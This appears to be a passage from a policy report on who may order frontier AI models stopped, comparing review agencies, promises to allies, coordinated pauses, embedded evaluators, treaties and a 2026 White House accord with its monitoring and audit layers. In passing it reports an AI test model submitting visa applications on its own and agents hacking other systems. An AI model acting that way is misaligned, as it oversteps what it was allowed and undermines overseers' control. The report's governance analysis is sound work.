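Many people in AI safety think CAISI is too exposed to politics to regulate anyone, since its leaders serve at the commerce secretary's pleasure. Rasser agrees, and would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and make them publish unclassified findings. To those who fear that the industry would capture the agency, he replies that June was already worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off a worldwide shutdown. (The competitor, Amazon, is also an investor in Anthropic.)

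The agency would restrain the government only if Commerce couldn't bypass it, and Rasser doesn't propose taking away the department's power to issue is-informed letters. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* addresses this problem, arguing that export control shouldn't be a "black box" beside the rest of AI regulation and that Congress should hold export directives to the same standards.

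### Promises to allies

Rasser hopes that allied governments would recognise the agency's reviews as their own. Many of them are more immediately worried that Washington will cut off their access to American AI. Reiners (2026) recommends in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the United States guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology. His publisher, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), had already urged Washington in *Tech 2030* to restore trust that it won't block transfers of advanced technology to Europe.

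The EU has asked for such a guarantee. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, while Fable 5 was offline. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration and asked above all for assurances about future access to advanced chips and models. Reiners reports that he received none, not even informal ones.

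Reiners thinks Europe's fears are overblown, because the United States could pressure its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He may be right about Washington's motives in June, but a hospital in Lyon would lose access to its model whether officials meant to coerce Europe or had only reacted hastily to a jailbreak.

Washington could guarantee notice, for instance by promising to warn an ally ten days before cutting off access, except in an emergency. The ally would know at once if Washington broke the promise, but it could appeal to a court only if a law or treaty allowed this. The exception would need narrow wording, since the June order was an emergency measure.

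CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, observes that such a promise could influence the EU's choices now, while the EU is still writing its rules and its biggest investments in home-grown technology are only plans, but would change little later. CNAS concedes in the same article, which Lawfare also published, that no guarantee can put an American-owned cloud or AI system beyond the US government's reach.

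That concession matters because of a proposed EU law on hosting public data. According to Lawfare, the law's second security level would require a provider to show that no country outside the EU can see the data or use a "kill switch" to turn off the service. A promise from the US government would hardly be enough, because a later administration could break it. A European host with its own copy of the weights could keep a model running, but American providers have little reason to hand over the weights, which are their most valuable asset.

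In this case the major state that might refuse is the one making the promise. If it did, its allies could look for alternatives. Reiners points to cheap Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, and to joint efforts by the EU and Canada to strengthen their bargaining power.

### Developers that pause together

Companies could also stop without waiting for a government. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early version of this idea in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

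1. Developers or outside testers check advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. They study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause when a model fails a test, so it matters a great deal who runs the test. They consider versions in which developers act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, share a single auditor, or obey a law. A shared auditor could notice if one company quietly resumed early. Under a purely voluntary scheme, nobody outside the companies could check this or appeal. A developer that refused to join could overtake those that paused, and a scheme among American companies might not include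 any Chinese ones.

Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law could be an obstacle, since rivals normally may not agree to hold back their products. American executives called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, and plaintiffs have since filed antitrust suits over the alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A law that required or expressly permitted the pause would reduce this risk.

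The scheme mostly concerns research. If developers extended it to models already on sale, customers would suffer more than they did in June, when they could switch to a competitor. But leaving a comparable model available elsewhere would defeat much of the purpose of stopping a dangerous one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

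An embedded evaluator with enough access could find out whether the company's own researchers are still running a model that customers can no longer reach, which outside tests can't reveal. The evaluator couldn't order a stop unless a contract or law gave them that power, and they would be of little use to outsiders if the company could prevent them from publishing what they found. If a major state refused to let foreigners into its laboratories, evaluators approved by its own government would do little to reassure its rivals.

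An evaluator's independence is hard to guarantee even within one country. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that helped design the safeguards it now assesses, and another that agrees to leave major risks out of its report. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties and face independent reviews of their work. Her company sells AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but customers need to know who paid an evaluator and what the evaluator left out. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

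### An international inspector

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. They imagined a body that could inspect systems, restrict how companies deployed them and require audits. The restrictions would go beyond the powers of the IAEA, which inspects and reports but leaves enforcement to governments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of the idea of an IAEA-like body for AI in June 2023.

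In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries, rather than companies, according to how well they regulated AI. Members would refuse to buy products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and would stop selling it the chips it needed. A country that refused inspection would therefore lose trade without a vote to punish it.

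The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a much tougher draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, but people could keep using today's safer systems. The coalition's technical body would track chips and check what their owners did with them. If a country refused to comply, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy its AI hardware.

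Using that last resort against a nuclear-armed state might be more dangerous than the violation. The draft also mainly covers training, so it would do less about a finished model already on sale. Users would have to rely on their government to object for them, as in most treaties. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

In a 2024 study of verification written at MIRI, Scher and Thiergart note that fewer governments would need to take part if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries. They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for 2024 systems, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

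### What exists in late 2026

The United States has so far chosen voluntary arrangements. According to Bullock, the executive order of 2 June led to a programme in which the National Security Agency tests advanced models before release to see what they could do in a cyberattack. The programme's benchmarks are classified. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. If a company postpones a launch after one of these reviews, its customers can't look up whether the model failed a test or which one it failed.

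On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that some commentators mention is the same one-page document, since the phrase is its subtitle. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor their models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
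- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
- An outside auditor will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the audit reports and see that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. The Cato Institute adds that nobody has settled which government agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

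The administration demanded more of AI companies in October. A State Department spokesman disclosed that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the president's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt to exert more power over the companies. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February to recommend how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and jailbreaks.

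On 3 December, two months after the signing, officials and the signatories set dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. During a stop, an incident channel could let one government ask the other whether an order was genuine and what it covered, but it wouldn't let either government inspect the other's data centres.

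These arrangements don't give an outsider a right to check a stop. The accord's auditors report to the company's board, the government keeps its test results, and the channel with China is for officials. The auditors' task is to assess the company's safeguards, not to confirm that a withdrawn model is off.

### The proposals compared

The table answers the four questions from the start for each proposal. Where a proposal doesn't answer a question, the table gives the most natural answer.

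| Proposal | Was the issuer entitled? | Is the order genuine? | Whom does it cover? | Did the recipient carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law with tests | Yes, if the law lets the government block or reverse a release | The government would have to publish or sign the order | Users of a model that fails | The tester could check, if the law required it |
| Rasser's review agency | A judge can compare the order with the law and the written findings | Outsiders could compare it with the unclassified findings | Everyone or only some users, depending on the danger | The agency checks the fix; someone must also check the cut |
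| Promises to allies | The ally can object if the order breaks the promise | Advance notice leaves time to ask Washington | Users in the countries that have the promise | The ally sees only its own loss of access |
| Coordinated pause | By contract, unless a law requires it | Developers can ask each other or their shared auditor | Developers that joined | A shared auditor could check |
| Embedded evaluators | They can't issue an order | They can see what the company received | The companies that admit them | They could check customers' access and the company's own use |
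| International agreement | Yes, for countries that accepted the treaty | Governments can confirm it through the treaty body | Companies and data centres in member countries | Inspectors could check large known sites |

Most of these proposals cover who may order a stop in much more detail than how to prevent forged orders. Any of the proposed bodies could easily correct this by signing its orders and recording them in a public log. Checking that access has ended is harder. For a hosted model, embedded evaluators are the most promising addition because they could see internal use. They would work best alongside one of the other proposals, because somebody else has to decide on the stop.

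### One authority or several?

The main argument for one national authority is speed. An agent that has broken into another company may do most of its damage within hours, and an official who has to reach four colleagues on a Friday night may act too late. If six bodies approve a bad order, each can blame the others, so having a single authority also makes it clear whom Congress should question and whom a company should sue.

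People who want several authorities involved in stop decisions can cite the June order, which the Commerce Department issued alone on a disputed reading of the law. A second body might have asked why the order covered Canada, though perhaps not if it answered to the same president. A court or an allied government would be a better check but probably slower.

Different rules for starting and continuing a stop would preserve most of the speed. One official could order a stop lasting, say, three days, which would end automatically unless a court or an independent agency approved an extension. This would limit the harm from a hasty order without letting a judge's absence delay an urgent one. The law would also have to bar the official from reissuing an expired order without new evidence.

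### Secrecy or publication?

Some secrecy has a sound purpose. If developers can read the test questions, they can train a model to pass them without making it safer. A detailed description of a jailbreak helps people repeat it, and publishing classified benchmarks may reveal which attacks American agencies know how to carry out.

If the standards are secret, a small developer that isn't allowed to read them can't comply, and a foreign customer can't tell whether officials treated two providers equally. Secrecy also makes it easier to punish a company for its politics, because nobody can point to a competitor that did the same thing and kept its model online.

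The two sides are partly talking about different documents. A government can publish the threshold, the order, its legal basis and its expiry date while keeping the test questions and the jailbreak secret. Food inspectors can likewise publish the permitted level of a poison without saying which factories they will visit. Rasser's agency would come close to this arrangement by producing both public and classified assessments. Disputes about the secret evidence would still need a judge or committee with permission to see it.

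### Would Washington or Beijing obey?

An international body with its own stop power could hold rival countries to the same rules. A country is more likely to give up a dangerous model if it knows that its rival must do the same, and neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to make that decision alone. Governments have accepted intrusive rules before, as when members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed that a rival could demand an inspection almost anywhere on their territory.

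They agreed to inspections, but they did not agree to let a foreign official close their factories. Even for inspections, the recent record is discouraging. American inspections in Russia stopped during the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Iran has kept the IAEA away from its bombed sites. President Trump opposes compulsory AI rules at home, so he would be very unlikely to accept them from an office in Vienna or Geneva. China would object if most of the machines and engineers that could carry out a stop were American.

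Scher and Thiergart's work depends on governments strongly wanting an agreement. They also acknowledge that an agreement might be unnecessary if export controls on chips and very good security preserved the American lead, at least in the short term. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws. An administration that believed this would have little reason to share the power to stop a model.

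A more plausible treaty would have each government promise to use its own powers to stop a model under agreed conditions, with international inspectors reporting whether it did. Neither the United States nor China would have to obey a foreign order, and each would learn something about the other's compliance. If a member broke its promise, the others could refuse to sell it chips or buy its AI products. That threat would worry most countries, but it would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and run many of the models that other members use.
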